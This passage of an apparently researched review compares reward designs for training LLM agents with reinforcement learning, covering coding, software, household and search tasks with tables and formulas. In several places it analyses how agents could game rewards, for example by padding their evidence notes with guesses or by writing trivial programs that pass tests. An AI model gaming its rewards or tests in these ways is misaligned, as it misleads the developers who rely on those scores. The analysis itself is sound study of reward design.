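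They also replaced the multi-turn formula with a mixture of a discounted return and a weakened outcome term:

$$A_{i,k} = N\Big(\sum_{l\ge k}\gamma^{\,l-k}r_{i,l}+\gamma^{K-k}o_i\Big)+0.3\,N(o_i)$$

Here K is the number of turns and γ is 0.9. The table shows results for the larger model on 50 new tasks, each attempted four times:

| Training | Steps | Attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.0% |
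| GRPO, sparse reward | 480 | 54.0% |
| Multi-turn GRPO, sparse reward | 60 | 68.0% |
| Multi-turn GRPO, original turn rewards | 187 | 54.0% |
| Mixed formula, turn rewards not yet calibrated | 251 | 56.5% |
| Mixed formula, calibrated turn rewards | not stated | 69.5% |

Calibrated turn rewards beat the sparse reward by only 1.5 points, or three attempts out of 200, even though they used reference tool calls, which an outcome reward doesn't use. The larger differences between runs are hard to attribute to the reward, because the runs also differed in learning rate and length. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the 14-point gap between the sparse reward and the original turn rewards to the learning rate, and only 5%, or less than one point, to advantage misalignment.

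The two sparse runs show how much other settings matter. They differed by 14 points, but if the reward was only the outcome, as the paper describes it in its results for the smaller model, every per-turn term was zero and multi-turn GRPO was the same as GRPO. After calibration, the smaller model also scored anywhere from 59.1% to 68.0% depending on the learning rate, the number of steps and the prompt, a range that includes the untrained model's 63.8%.

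### BEACON: comparing rollouts that reached the same milestone

When training Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on ALFWorld, the simulated household, Wang, Yan and colleagues found that between 39% and 47% of rollouts reached at least one milestone and then failed the task, while fewer than 27% succeeded. A failed rollout in a group with a success gets a negative advantage and does change the policy, so they overstate the loss when they describe all the failures as yielding no learning signal. A better measure is the share of samples whose advantage was close to zero. With GRPO, this share started near 100% and was still about 55% after 150 training steps, while with BEACON it fell from 45% to about 10%.

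The same researchers found that GRPO often gave the same action in the same state a positive advantage in one rollout and a negative advantage in another, because the first rollout succeeded and the second failed. At its peak, this happened to more than 40% of the state-action pairs that occurred in several rollouts. These conflicts average out with enough data, but they waste much of each update.

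BEACON processes a group of eight rollouts in four steps:

1. A detector marks the turns that complete a subgoal. In ALFWorld it matches patterns in the environment's text, such as a message that the agent has picked up or heated an object. In WebShop, the simulated shop, it looks for page changes that lead towards the product. ScienceWorld reports its subgoals directly.
2. These turns divide the rollout into segments, each ending at a milestone. Whatever follows the last milestone forms a final, incomplete segment.
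3. Each action in a completed segment earns a reward that is larger the closer the action is to the milestone. Actions in the incomplete segment earn 0.
4. Each action gets two advantages, one for the outcome of the whole rollout and one for its segment, which BEACON adds together.

If milestone k occurs at turn $t_k$, the reward for an earlier turn t in its segment is

$$r_t = R_{\text{ms}}\,\gamma^{\,t_k-t}$$

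with γ = 0.95, and the segment advantage is

$$A^{\text{seg}}_{i,t} = r_t-\frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{j\in G_k}\bar r^{(j)}_k$$

where $G_k$ is the set of rollouts that reached at least k milestones, and $\bar r^{(j)}_k$ is the average reward per turn in rollout j's k-th segment. The final advantage is $N(o_i)+\lambda A^{\text{seg}}_{i,t}$, with λ = 1.

The comparison is meant to protect early turns from later mistakes. If an agent picks up the apple efficiently and then fails at the fridge, its segment advantage for the apple still depends only on how its path to that point compares with others'. This assumes that once an agent reaches a milestone, what happens next doesn't depend on how it got there. Wang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this is only approximate when early choices use up something needed later, such as time, which was limited in ALFWorld, where their agents had at most 30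 turns.

#### What the formula rewards

Suppose every rollout in the comparison takes ten turns to reach the first milestone, picking up an apple, and $R_{\text{ms}}$ is 1. The last action earns 1 and the first earns 0.95⁹, or 0.63. The average over the ten turns is 0.80, so the first action has a segment advantage of −0.17 and the last has +0.20. The first five actions, such as walking to the room where the apple is, all have negative advantages, even though the agent couldn't have reached the milestone without some of them.

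The first step gets −0.17 whether or not it was good, even if it was necessary and every rollout took it. If half the rollouts took a shortcut and reached the milestone in two turns, the baseline rises to about 0.89, and the slower rollouts' first actions get −0.26. The formula rewards speed, which makes sense when the extra turns were wasted.

The segment advantage doesn't directly reward reaching the milestone. Among the rollouts that reached it, the advantages average out to zero, because each rollout's average counts equally in the baseline. A rollout that never reached the milestone is left out of the comparison and gets no segment advantage. In a group where every rollout failed, the first step of a ten-turn route to the apple gets −0.17, while an aimless first step in a rollout that never reached the apple gets 0. For the same reason, BEACON's advantages differ from GRPO's by at most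 0.04 in the four-rollout example.

The rule also matches milestones by number. If one agent opens the fridge first and another picks up the apple first, both actions count as milestone 1, so the formula compares two different activities. An agent that picks up the apple, drops it and picks it up again may collect two milestones, since the detector identifies milestones from single transitions.

One published experiment tests this reading. With γ = 1, every action in a completed segment earns 1, so the average is also 1, every segment advantage is zero, and BEACON should behave exactly like GRPO. On ALFWorld, BEACON scored 71.8% and GRPO 72.8%, as expected, but on WebShop BEACON scored 64.1% and GRPO 56.8%. Either two runs of the same algorithm can differ by seven points, or the code doesn't follow the formula. There is some reason to suspect the code, because an illustration shows GRPO giving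 +7.50 to a successful rollout, and normalising a group of eight pass/fail outcomes can't produce more than about 2.65.

#### Results and ablations

Whatever the code does, the reported gains are large. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GiGPO, which compares actions that different rollouts took in the same state, as the stronger baseline:

| Test | GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
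| ALFWorld, short tasks | 76.7% | 90.7% | 96.8% |
| ALFWorld, medium tasks | 73.9% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| ALFWorld, long tasks | 53.5% | 79.5% | 92.9% |
| ALFWorld, all tasks | 72.8% | 86.1% | 91.4% |
| WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 75.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 21.1% | 25.8% | 45.3% |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, BEACON's lead over GiGPO on all ALFWorld tasks shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.7.

The most striking comparison, 92.9% against 53.5%, calls for caution. The long-task results are identical to those for a single type of task, finding and moving two objects. The evaluation used 128 attempts across six task types, so the 92.9% probably comes from a few dozen attempts at most. Thirteen successes out of 14 would give that figure. BEACON's overall 91.4% corresponds to 117 of 128, but no whole number out of 128 gives GRPO's 72.8% or GiGPO's 86.1%, so the baselines' scores may come from a different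 evaluation. All the training runs used one random seed.

The ablations show that the milestones must be real. Replacing them with five randomly chosen turns gave 74.2% success on ALFWorld, close to GRPO's result, while ignoring half of the real milestones gave 82.8%. Removing the outcome advantage lowered ALFWorld success to 23.4%, because the agent learned to reach intermediate milestones in ways that didn't lead to success. The same change lowered the WebShop result by less than eight points, because each page towards the right product brings the agent closer to buying it.

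BEACON uses the detector's output, while GRPO and GiGPO do not. Wang, Yan and colleagues didn't run GRPO on a score that adds milestones to the outcome, so their experiments can't separate the value of knowing the milestones from the value of the segment comparison.

### Comparisons in which every version gets the same rewards

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, did hold the information constant. They trained agents to deal with simulated users in five environments, for example by planning a trip around the user's preferences, and tested them on eight. The environment rewards individual turns, and every version of the training receives the same rewards. The versions differ in two choices, the score of the whole rollout and the credit for each turn:

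$$A_{i,k}=\frac{\tilde r_{i,k}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rollouts' scores, and $\tilde r_{i,k}$ is the credit for the turn.

If $\tilde r_{i,k}$ is just the turn's own reward, training collapses. Suppose half the rollouts in a group earn 1 on a single turn out of sixteen, and the rest earn nothing. Then μ and σ are both 0.5, so the rewarded turn gets +1 and every other turn gets −1, including the other fifteen turns of each successful rollout. In one environment, where the agent has to guess what the user is thinking of, this rule would discourage the questions that make a correct guess possible.

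Qian and colleagues compared three alternatives for the turn's credit. It can be the same for every turn, as in GRPO, or the discounted reward-to-go, or the turn's own reward moved into the range from 0.5 to 1 so that an unrewarded turn still gets something. The rollout's score is either the plain sum of its rewards or a discounted sum in which early rewards count for more. The table gives average test scores:

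| Credit for each turn | Score of the rollout | 8-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all turns | Discounted sum | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Reward-to-go | Discounted sum | 0.554 | 0.490 |
| Own reward, moved to 0.5–1 | Discounted sum | 0.534 | 0.515 |
| Same for all turns | Plain sum | 0.508 | 0.466 |

Discounting the rollout's score improved both models' results by about 0.06. Giving turns different amounts of credit made the results slightly worse in all four comparisons, so in these environments the turn rewards were useful mainly because they gave the rollout a better score. Qian and colleagues suggest that their simple rules misjudge which turns matter, since reward-to-go gives more credit to turns just before a reward, and the decisive question may have come much earlier.

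Ding and colleagues say that choosing the right discount is crucial to their method, but their results are less clear. Their agent solves maths problems by writing and running Python code, over at most three turns in training. Each turn loses 0.1 for a badly formatted tool call, and the last turn earns 1 for a correct answer. A failed rollout earns up to 0.5, depending on how closely its code resembles that of successful rollouts in its group. This partial credit requires no outside information, but it doesn't help when every rollout in a group fails, because there is no successful code to compare with.

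They added the parts one by one and averaged scores on two maths tests. GRPO scored 43.9. Rewards for individual turns raised this to 46.2, adding a discount of 0.9 lowered it to 45.3, and adding the similarity reward raised it to 46.9. Their case for the discount rests mainly on another comparison, in which 0.9 beat no discount by 46.9 to 46.2. But the result for no discount matches the version with only turn rewards to two decimals on both tests. If it is the same run, the comparison changed both the discount and the similarity reward, and in the only test that isolated the discount, it lowered the score. In the main experiment, with longer training, the full method beat GRPO by 51.3 to 49.8 across five tests.

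Results differ on whether to normalise rewards within each turn or pool all turns together. In *MTDrive*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a model to plan a car's path for the next four seconds. The model receives a description of any collision risk or departure from the road and revises the plan, for up to six turns. Averaging the plans' scores into one reward per rollout gave a driving score of 94.2 out of 100. Normalising each plan's score against the same turn in other rollouts gave 95.2, and normalising over all turns together gave 96.2. In Tev's small test, same-turn normalisation led to one more solved task than pooling. When all rollouts do almost equally well at a turn, pooling keeps the differences small, whereas same-turn normalisation inflates them, as in the 0.01 example. Credit assignment is unusually easy in driving because each turn produces a complete plan that a program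 can score immediately.

Hu, Dai and colleagues tested turn-level credit for search agents without using correct answers. They sample several rollouts on a question, group the final answers by meaning, and weight each group by how common it is and how well the retrieved documents support it. Each turn's reward is the rise in the model's log-probability of its rollout's answer group, multiplied by the group's weight. For example, if five of eight rollouts answer "Vienna", the weight is 0.625 before the adjustment for evidence. With that weight, a search that raises the probability of "Vienna" from 0.1 to 0.4 gets a reward of 0.625 × ln 4, or 0.87. The last turn's reward also includes the weight itself.

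They call this a potential, but it depends on the rollout's eventual answer, which isn't yet determined at that turn. The guarantee that a potential leaves the best policy unchanged therefore doesn't apply. The reward also favours whatever answer the model already tends to give, unless the evidence overrides that tendency.

With the full method, a 4-billion-parameter model gave the exact answer 36.0% of the time, averaged over seven question-answering tests. It scored 34.6% without the turn rewards, and 35.1% when the turn rewards were added up and every turn of a rollout got the same advantage. GRPO trained on the correct answers scored 37.1%. Giving each turn separate credit added 0.9 points on average, but the gain came from one test, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it was 8 points. On the other six tests, giving every turn the same advantage scored 0.3 points higher on average.

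## Does rewarding the share of tests passed produce better coding models?

Programming problems usually come with tests, so developers can give partial credit for code without writing milestones or training a progress estimator. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a pass-rate reward with a binary reward, which a program earns only by passing every test. The pass-rate reward sometimes sped up early learning, but it didn't produce better models.

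### A controlled comparison

Li and colleagues trained three models on 3,521 programming-contest problems and tested them on 403 newer ones. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 attempts per problem. The two runs in each comparison differed only in the reward.

All three models trained with GRPO. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, also trained with RLOO (reinforce leave-one-out). RLOO likewise needs no learned value model. It compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts on the same problem:

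$$A_i = r_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the share of test problems solved in a single attempt, and the share solved at least once in sixteen:

| Model and algorithm | One attempt, binary | One attempt, pass rate | Sixteen attempts, binary | Sixteen attempts, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
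| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

On single attempts, the pass-rate reward made almost no difference to two of the models and lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 2.2 points. On sixteen attempts, models trained with it scored 1.7 to 2.3 points lower in all four comparisons. These differences are small. In the first comparison, 15 test problems were solved only by the model trained on the binary reward and 8 only by the model trained on the pass-rate reward. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. It is more convincing that all four differences go in the same direction, but the comparisons use the same test problems, and Li and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. The evidence that partial credit didn't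 help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

Partial credit is supposed to help most on problems the model can't yet solve. The two versions of the DeepSeek model had the same result on 97% of the training problems. Both solved 2,650 problems, neither solved 774, and each solved about half of the remaining 97. So the pass-rate reward didn't enable the model to solve a new set of harder problems.

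Rewarding the share of tests passed sped up early training under GRPO, but much less under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest the difference arises because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This can give a failed attempt that passes slightly more tests than other failures as much weight as a real solution, whereas under RLOO its advantage stays small.

### Why more feedback didn't help

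The scores varied too much for the pass-rate reward to be nearly binary, which rules out the possible explanation that programs tend to pass either all the tests or none. Excluding groups in which every program had the same score, 47.2% of scores lay strictly between 0 and 1, and 77.5% of groups contained at least three different scores.

Li and colleagues then examined what the model learned from these scores. They took a model from early in pass-rate training and selected 392 problems that it had failed in all sixteen attempts but that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, could solve. For each problem, they made one small GRPO update on the failed attempts and measured how much it changed the log-probability of DeepSeek-R1's correct program. The change was close to zero on most problems. When they added a rewritten copy of the correct program to the group of attempts, with a reward of 1, the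 update raised the log-probability noticeably more.

The second result is unsurprising, since the update trained the model on a paraphrase of the program it was tested on. The test is also narrow, because the model could have moved towards a different correct program. But the results suggest that when every attempt fails, partial credit moves the model only slightly towards a solution.

Training seems to push the model only weakly toward the correct program because updates from different attempts often conflict. For 20 of the problems, Li and colleagues made a separate update for each failed program. In many groups of attempts, some updates made the correct program more likely and others made it less likely, so they largely cancelled out.

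One example asks for a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other numbers in the original grid, modulo 12345 (the remainder after dividing by 12345). An efficient program keeps a running product of everything before each cell and another of everything after it, reducing both modulo 12345 to keep the numbers small. A brute-force program instead multiplied the whole grid into one exact integer and divided it by each number in turn. This works on small grids, but a grid of 100,000 six-digit numbers gives an integer with more than 500,000 digits, which the program must divide 100,000 times. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time.

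The brute-force program can't be fixed by first reducing the integer modulo 12345, because ordinary division would then give wrong answers. It needs a different algorithm. Another program in the group had a logical error and passed fewer tests, but Li and colleagues judge it the more useful starting point. If the program with the logical error passed 16% of the tests and two other programs each passed 50%, GRPO would give it an advantage of −1.41 and the brute-force program +1.41.

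To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and needed only a small fix, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on heuristics that happened to satisfy the tests, or was too slow. Of the 392 problems, 318 had failures of both kinds. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 problems, at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage.

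The first figure stayed between 28.8% and 37.4% when they changed the judge's instructions or used GPT-5.4 as the judge. The second was less stable, falling from 57% to between 21% and 27% with GPT-5.4. Comparing only the best program of each kind also favours whichever kind is more common, since it has more chances to score highly. In nearly two thirds of the problems that had both kinds, the best helpful program did at least as well as the best harmful one, so the pass rate is a noisy guide to progress but still has some value.

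It is also debatable whether a slow but logically correct program should count as harmful. Programming contests often give it points on purpose.

### Giving harder tests more weight

The International Olympiad in Informatics divides each problem into subtasks of different difficulty, and contestants earn points for each subtask they complete. The reward in *MiMo* (2025), the technical report on a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi, follows this rule. Several models first attempt each problem many times, and the developers group the tests into difficulty levels by how often those attempts pass them. They then use one of two schemes:

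- The soft scheme divides each level's points equally among its tests and adds up the points for the tests passed.
- The strict scheme awards a level's points only if the program passes every test in that level and in all easier levels.

Suppose a problem has 60 easy tests, 30 medium and 10 hard, and each level is worth a third of the reward. A brute-force program that passes the easy tests and 24 of the medium ones scores as follows:

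| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Binary | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.84 |
| Soft scheme | 0.60 |
| Strict scheme | 0.33 |

Both schemes reduce the credit for brute force without removing it. The strict scheme also guards against rewarding programs that guess. If "no" is the correct answer to half the tests at every level, a program that always prints "no" scores 0.5 under the pass rate and the soft scheme, but 0 under the strict one.

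*MiMo* also gives a practical reason for partial credit. Its training replaces groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, so hard problems waste computing time under a binary reward. Partial credit could make training more efficient without improving the final model.

Xiaomi's report compares its two schemes with a baseline in a graph. Li and colleagues call this only a brief evaluation within a larger training recipe, and they tested a similar reward themselves. They sorted tests into easy, medium and hard using three models' pass rates, and gave harder tests more weight. The DeepSeek model trained this way solved 40.4% of problems in one attempt and 55.3% in sixteen. With the binary reward, the result was slightly higher for one attempt and 2.3 points higher for sixteen. But Xiaomi hasn't published all the details of its reward, so Li and colleagues had to approximate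 it, and they didn't test the strict scheme.

### Starting with partial credit and then removing it

If partial credit helps early and misleads later, a developer could switch to the binary reward partway through. Li and colleagues tried this with the DeepSeek model, using the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the other 512. The model solved 40.6% of problems in one attempt and 57.8% in sixteen, almost the same as with the binary reward alone. Switching seems to have avoided the pass rate's loss on sixteen attempts.

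The same schedule had a large effect in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces a set of problems called DELTA, some of which come from Manufactoria, an old puzzle game about sorting robots that carry strips of coloured tape. The model has to write a program that reads colours from the front of the tape, paints colours onto the end, and accepts or rejects the robot. In one family of 742 training puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Sun and colleagues invented the programming language, so the model can't have seen solutions in it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of the test puzzles even with 128 attempts at each.

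They trained it in three ways:

1. With the binary reward, the model learned nothing, because every attempt scored 0.
2. With the pass rate, it improved for about 100 updates and then levelled off. Fewer than 0.01% of its programs were completely correct.
3. With the pass rate first and then the binary reward, fewer than 1% of its programs were correct for about another 450 updates. Then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

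Partial credit apparently got the model to the point where it occasionally wrote a correct program by chance. Sun and colleagues sampled 768 programs per update, so even if only one in a thousand were correct, about half the updates would contain a success for the binary reward to reinforce. The pass rate is less useful for the last step because a poor program can already score well. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test in which the robot should be rejected.

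Partial credit didn't work on a harder family of puzzles, where the pass rate rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a correct program. Nor was it the only way to get started on the first family. Training on simpler puzzles and then on pattern-matching puzzles brought the model to nearly complete mastery, but number-comparison puzzles of similar difficulty didn't help. Sun and colleagues prefer partial credit because it doesn't require finding related problems that happen to help.

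The two studies differ mainly in how well the models could solve the problems before training. The puzzle model never succeeded at first, whereas Li and colleagues' models could already solve many of their training problems, so they could learn from the binary reward. Sun and colleagues also found that a model could learn from the binary reward in another part of DELTA, where programs simulate bouncing balls. Qwen3-4B sometimes solved these problems before training, and with the binary reward alone its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% after about 200 updates.

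That doesn't explain the 774 contest problems that neither of Li and colleagues' models solved. If partial credit helped models solve hard problems in general, it should have helped with some of those. It likely worked on the puzzles because those in a family all need much the same method, so finding it by luck on one helps with hundreds of others. Contest problems need many different algorithms, so solving one may do little for the next.

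### From single programs to software agents

In both studies the model writes one program and submits it. Li and colleagues say their results may not apply to software agents, which read a repository, edit files and run tests over many turns. Success is usually rarer on such tasks, which strengthens the case for partial credit. But the pass rate is often a worse measure for these tasks, because most of a repository's tests pass before the agent does anything, as in Hou and colleagues' division-by-zero example.

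Researchers training software agents have therefore tended to keep the binary test result and add a graded score from a model. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model to read a complete rollout and answer whether it resolved the issue. The score is the probability of "yes" as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so it lies between 0 and 1. Their reward adds this score to the test result:

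| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tests confirm the issue is resolved | 1 + score |
| Agent finished, but the issue isn't resolved | score |
| Agent didn't finish | score − 0.5 |

With this reward, a 30-billion-parameter agent solved 54.8% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when it trained on test results alone. The difference is 15 issues, with one attempt at each. As Sahu and Pandey's repeated trainings of a computer-use agent suggest, a gap of this size can arise from the training run itself. The combined reward also did best on four other benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation:

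| Benchmark | Tests only | Reward model only | Tests and reward model | Poorly calibrated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 20.0% | 20.4% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.3% | 33.0% | 35.7% | 21.0% |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 18.5% | 18.8% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | 30.0% | 31.3% | 32.5% | 15.0% |

The last column shows how much the quality of the reward model matters. Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models that seemed equally good at picking the best of several attempts at an issue. One raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 points and the other by 4.5. Training with one went smoothly, but training with the other collapsed. Picking the best attempt only requires the top score to be right, whereas training uses the scores of all the attempts. The model that failed was worse overall at separating successful attempts from failed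 ones, and about three times worse calibrated, meaning that its scores matched the real chances of success less closely.

Given one successful and one failed rollout, even the final reward model scores the failed one higher 22% to 25% of the time, depending on the agent. The formula still never rewards a failure more than a success, because a success always earns at least 1 and a failure at most 1. But when every attempt in a group fails, the reward model alone ranks the rollouts that finished. It was trained on examples labelled only as successes or failures, so a high score means that a rollout resembles a success. The rollout may have made real progress, or it may just have a convincing wrong answer. Shum and colleagues don't separate the effect on groups where every attempt failed from the effect on other groups.

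### Rubrics for how the agent works

A reward can also cover the agent's way of working. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, generate a separate rubric for each issue. Its items can specify which files and functions the agent should change, what kind of edit it should make, whether it avoids repeating useless checks, and how many steps it should need. A trained model scores the finished rollout against the rubric, giving a total s between 0 and 1. Although their abstract describes feedback on intermediate steps, the training reward is one number for the whole rollout:

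$$R = \begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests fail}\\ \gamma+(1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if they pass}\end{cases}$$

Here γ is a margin between 0.5 and 1, not a discount factor. With γ = 0.8, failed rollouts earn at most 0.2 and successful ones at least 0.8. The success bonus is four times the full rubric score, as in Tev, and in both cases the weighting cancels when every rollout fails.

The rubric can then reward tidy behaviour more than progress. An agent that gives up after a few sensible steps may score higher on repetition and step count than one that nearly fixes the bug after a long search. Items that name particular files can also penalise a valid fix in other files.

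Han and colleagues tested the reward on SWE-bench Verified with two sizes of model. Both had first learned to imitate successful rollouts:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Tests only | Tests and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% |

Compared with training on tests alone, adding the rubric gained 2.7 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger. Both also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue, though the rubric rewards something close to that directly. Much of the smaller model's apparent gain is due to a weak comparison, because training on tests alone made it worse than it had been before. The rubric reward improved on that starting point by only 1.1 points.

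In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a rubric to produce better examples for the model to imitate, without reinforcement learning. At each turn, the agent proposes several actions. A judge model scores them on whether they follow a recommended workflow, gain useful information, make good use of what the agent already knows, and avoid errors. The agent carries out the highest-scoring one. Only rollouts that pass all the tests become training examples.

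A 36-billion-parameter model initially solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Training it to imitate successful rollouts chosen by tests alone raised this to 36.6%. With a judge choosing among three actions per turn, the success rate was 39.3%, and with five it was 42.6%. The trained model also tended to make fewer avoidable errors and finish in fewer turns. In a second experiment with a stronger starting model, test-only selection lowered the success rate from 48.0% to 46.8%, while having the judge choose among three actions raised it to 50.6%.

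The judge could see the correct fix, so it could steer the agent towards the right files as well as towards good habits. Huang and colleagues don't report a version in which the judge couldn't see the fix. Their method also gives no credit to failed rollouts, so it can't help with an issue that the agent never solves. Their results show that some successful rollouts make better examples than others. They leave using the rubric as a reinforcement-learning reward to future work.

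### Which rewards do open models use?

Published accounts describe openly released models trained with both partial and all-or-nothing rewards. Xiaomi trained the 7-billion-parameter MiMo with its difficulty-based reward and no extra rewards for format or length. Its report describes DeepSeek-R1 as rewarded for code only when the code passed every test. For software agents, Shum and colleagues list Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 among the models trained on feedback from running code, which they characterise as a sparse pass or fail. Li and colleagues name two research projects, PRIME and CURE, that used pass rates without testing how much they contributed. Apart from Xiaomi's account of MiMo, these descriptions come from other teams' papers. All concern work from 2025, and developers may have changed their rewards since.

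## What can be rewarded while a search agent gathers evidence and writes?

The answer to a factual question is usually just right or wrong, unlike a program, which can pass some of its tests and fail others. This leaves the developer little to grade when an agent searches for information before answering. But the developer knows the correct answer during training, and several methods use it to score the searches as well as the reply. Long reports have no single correct answer, so developers score them with rubrics.

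*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes the question "Who is the father of the father of modern experimental psychology?" Researchers call this a multi-hop question because the agent has to chain two facts. The correct answer is Maximilian Wundt. The agent's first search returns a page that names Wilhelm Wundt as the father of the field and also mentions his parents, including Maximilian. The agent notes only that Wilhelm is the father of the field. It then searches for Wilhelm's father, finds another page that names Maximilian, and notes his name.

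### Did the search find the answer?

The simplest signal is whether the correct answer appears in what the agent found. In *SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes down the relevant evidence after every search. A rollout earns a bonus of 0.2 if the correct answer appears anywhere in these notes, even if the final answer is wrong. The rest of the reward is mostly the final answer's F1 score, which measures its word overlap with the correct answer and runs from 0 to 1.

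Both searches in the Wundt rollout returned a page with the answer, but only the notes from the second search contain it. The first search would get credit if the pages were checked, and the second if the notes were. Zhong and colleagues check the notes and give one bonus per rollout, so this agent earns 0.2 with no indication of which search helped. As with Tev's progress reward, the bonus's small size makes no difference when every answer in the group scores 0.

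Checking the notes tests whether the agent recognised the evidence, which checking the pages does not. But the agent writes the notes itself, so it could earn the bonus by adding a guess from memory or listing every plausible name. Either check can also be passed by accident when the answer is a common word or a year.

If the first search had returned a page that named Wilhelm Wundt but didn't mention his parents, neither check would credit that search, even though the agent needs his name for the next query. Some question sets list the documents that support each answer, so a developer can reward the agent for finding those. Listing the documents requires more annotation, and the agent gets no credit for finding a different page that states the same fact.

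### Could the agent already answer?

Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSearch*, test whether the agent can use what it has found. After each search, they prompt the policy to answer the question from the rollout so far. The reward for search t is the F1 score of this intermediate answer minus the best score after any earlier search:

$$r_t=\text{F1}(a_t,a^*)-\max_{t'<t}\text{F1}(a_{t'},a^*)$$

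Here $a_t$ is the intermediate answer and $a^*$ is the correct one. Suppose the agent answers "Wilhelm Wundt" after the first search and the correct "Maximilian Wundt" after the second. The first answer has one of its two words right, so its F1 score is 0.5, and each search earns 0.5. But the first search earns credit only because the two men share a surname. If the question asked who directed a prize-winning film, an agent that had found only the film's title would earn 0 for the same amount of progress.

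The reward can also be negative. If a third search confuses the agent and it answers "Wilhelm Wundt" again, that search earns −0.5. Returning to the right answer afterwards earns nothing, because its score only equals the earlier best.

A second reward discourages unnecessary searches. If the intermediate answer first becomes exactly right after c searches, each search up to that point earns about 0.4/c − 0.05, and each later one loses 0.1. An agent that needs one search therefore earns 0.35 in total, and one that needs three earns 0.25. If no intermediate answer is right, every search earns 0.025, which encourages the agent to keep looking. But the agent can't tell when its answer is right, so it also loses 0.1 for a sensible search to confirm a correct answer it doubts.

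Sun and colleagues compared their method with several others, including Search-R1, a widely used method that rewards only the final answer. They report the share of answers that exactly match the correct one, averaged over six question sets. With a 3-billion-parameter model, their method scored 44.3% with 1.36 searches per question, while the better version of Search-R1 scored 34.6% with 1.91. With a 7-billion-parameter model, their method scored 48.0% and Search-R1 scored 46.8%, so the main benefit was fewer searches per question, 1.27 instead of 2.36.

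Removing the reward for stopping early lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only one point, but the model then made 3.28 searches per question. Removing the reward for better intermediate answers lowered both accuracy and the number of searches. Training mainly used PPO, which can credit each search separately. Training with GRPO on the sum of each rollout's rewards gave about the same accuracy, so the benefit of these rewards doesn't seem to depend on crediting individual searches.

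### Did the search make the correct answer more likely?

An intermediate answer can stay wrong while the model comes closer to the right one. IGPO, or information gain-based policy optimization, measures this with the probability that the policy gives to the correct answer. The reward for a turn is the rise in the logarithm of that probability:

$$r_t=\log\pi(a^*\mid h_t)-\log\pi(a^*\mid h_{t-1})$$

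where $h_t$ is the transcript up to and including turn t. Hu, Dai and colleagues' search agent used a similar difference, but for the answer that its own rollouts supported instead of the known correct one.

Liang and colleagues point out that this rise mixes the effects of the agent's reasoning, its query and the retrieved documents. Their method, IG-Search, measures only the effect of the documents and the agent's notes on them. It replaces these with documents and notes from N randomly chosen searches on other questions, and compares the probabilities:

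$$\text{IG}_t=\log\pi(a^*\mid C_t^{\text{real}})-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\pi(a^*\mid C_t^{\text{rand},j})$$

Here $C_t^{\text{real}}$ is the transcript as it happened, and each $C_t^{\text{rand},j}$ is the same transcript with the material from search t replaced. Liang and colleagues use N = 3. For the Wundt question, they give these values:

| Average log-probability per answer token | First search | Second search |
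|---|---|---|
| With the real documents | −2.07 | −0.41 |
| With random documents | −3.59 | −1.15 |
| Gain from the real documents | 1.52 | 0.74 |

The second search gets a smaller reward because the first page already contained the answer. IGPO's formula would give the second search −0.41 − (−2.07) = 1.66 on the same figures, more than twice as much. Most of the difference comes from the model's reasoning and its query about Wilhelm Wundt's father, which raised the log-probability from −2.07 to −1.15 even when the documents that followed were irrelevant.

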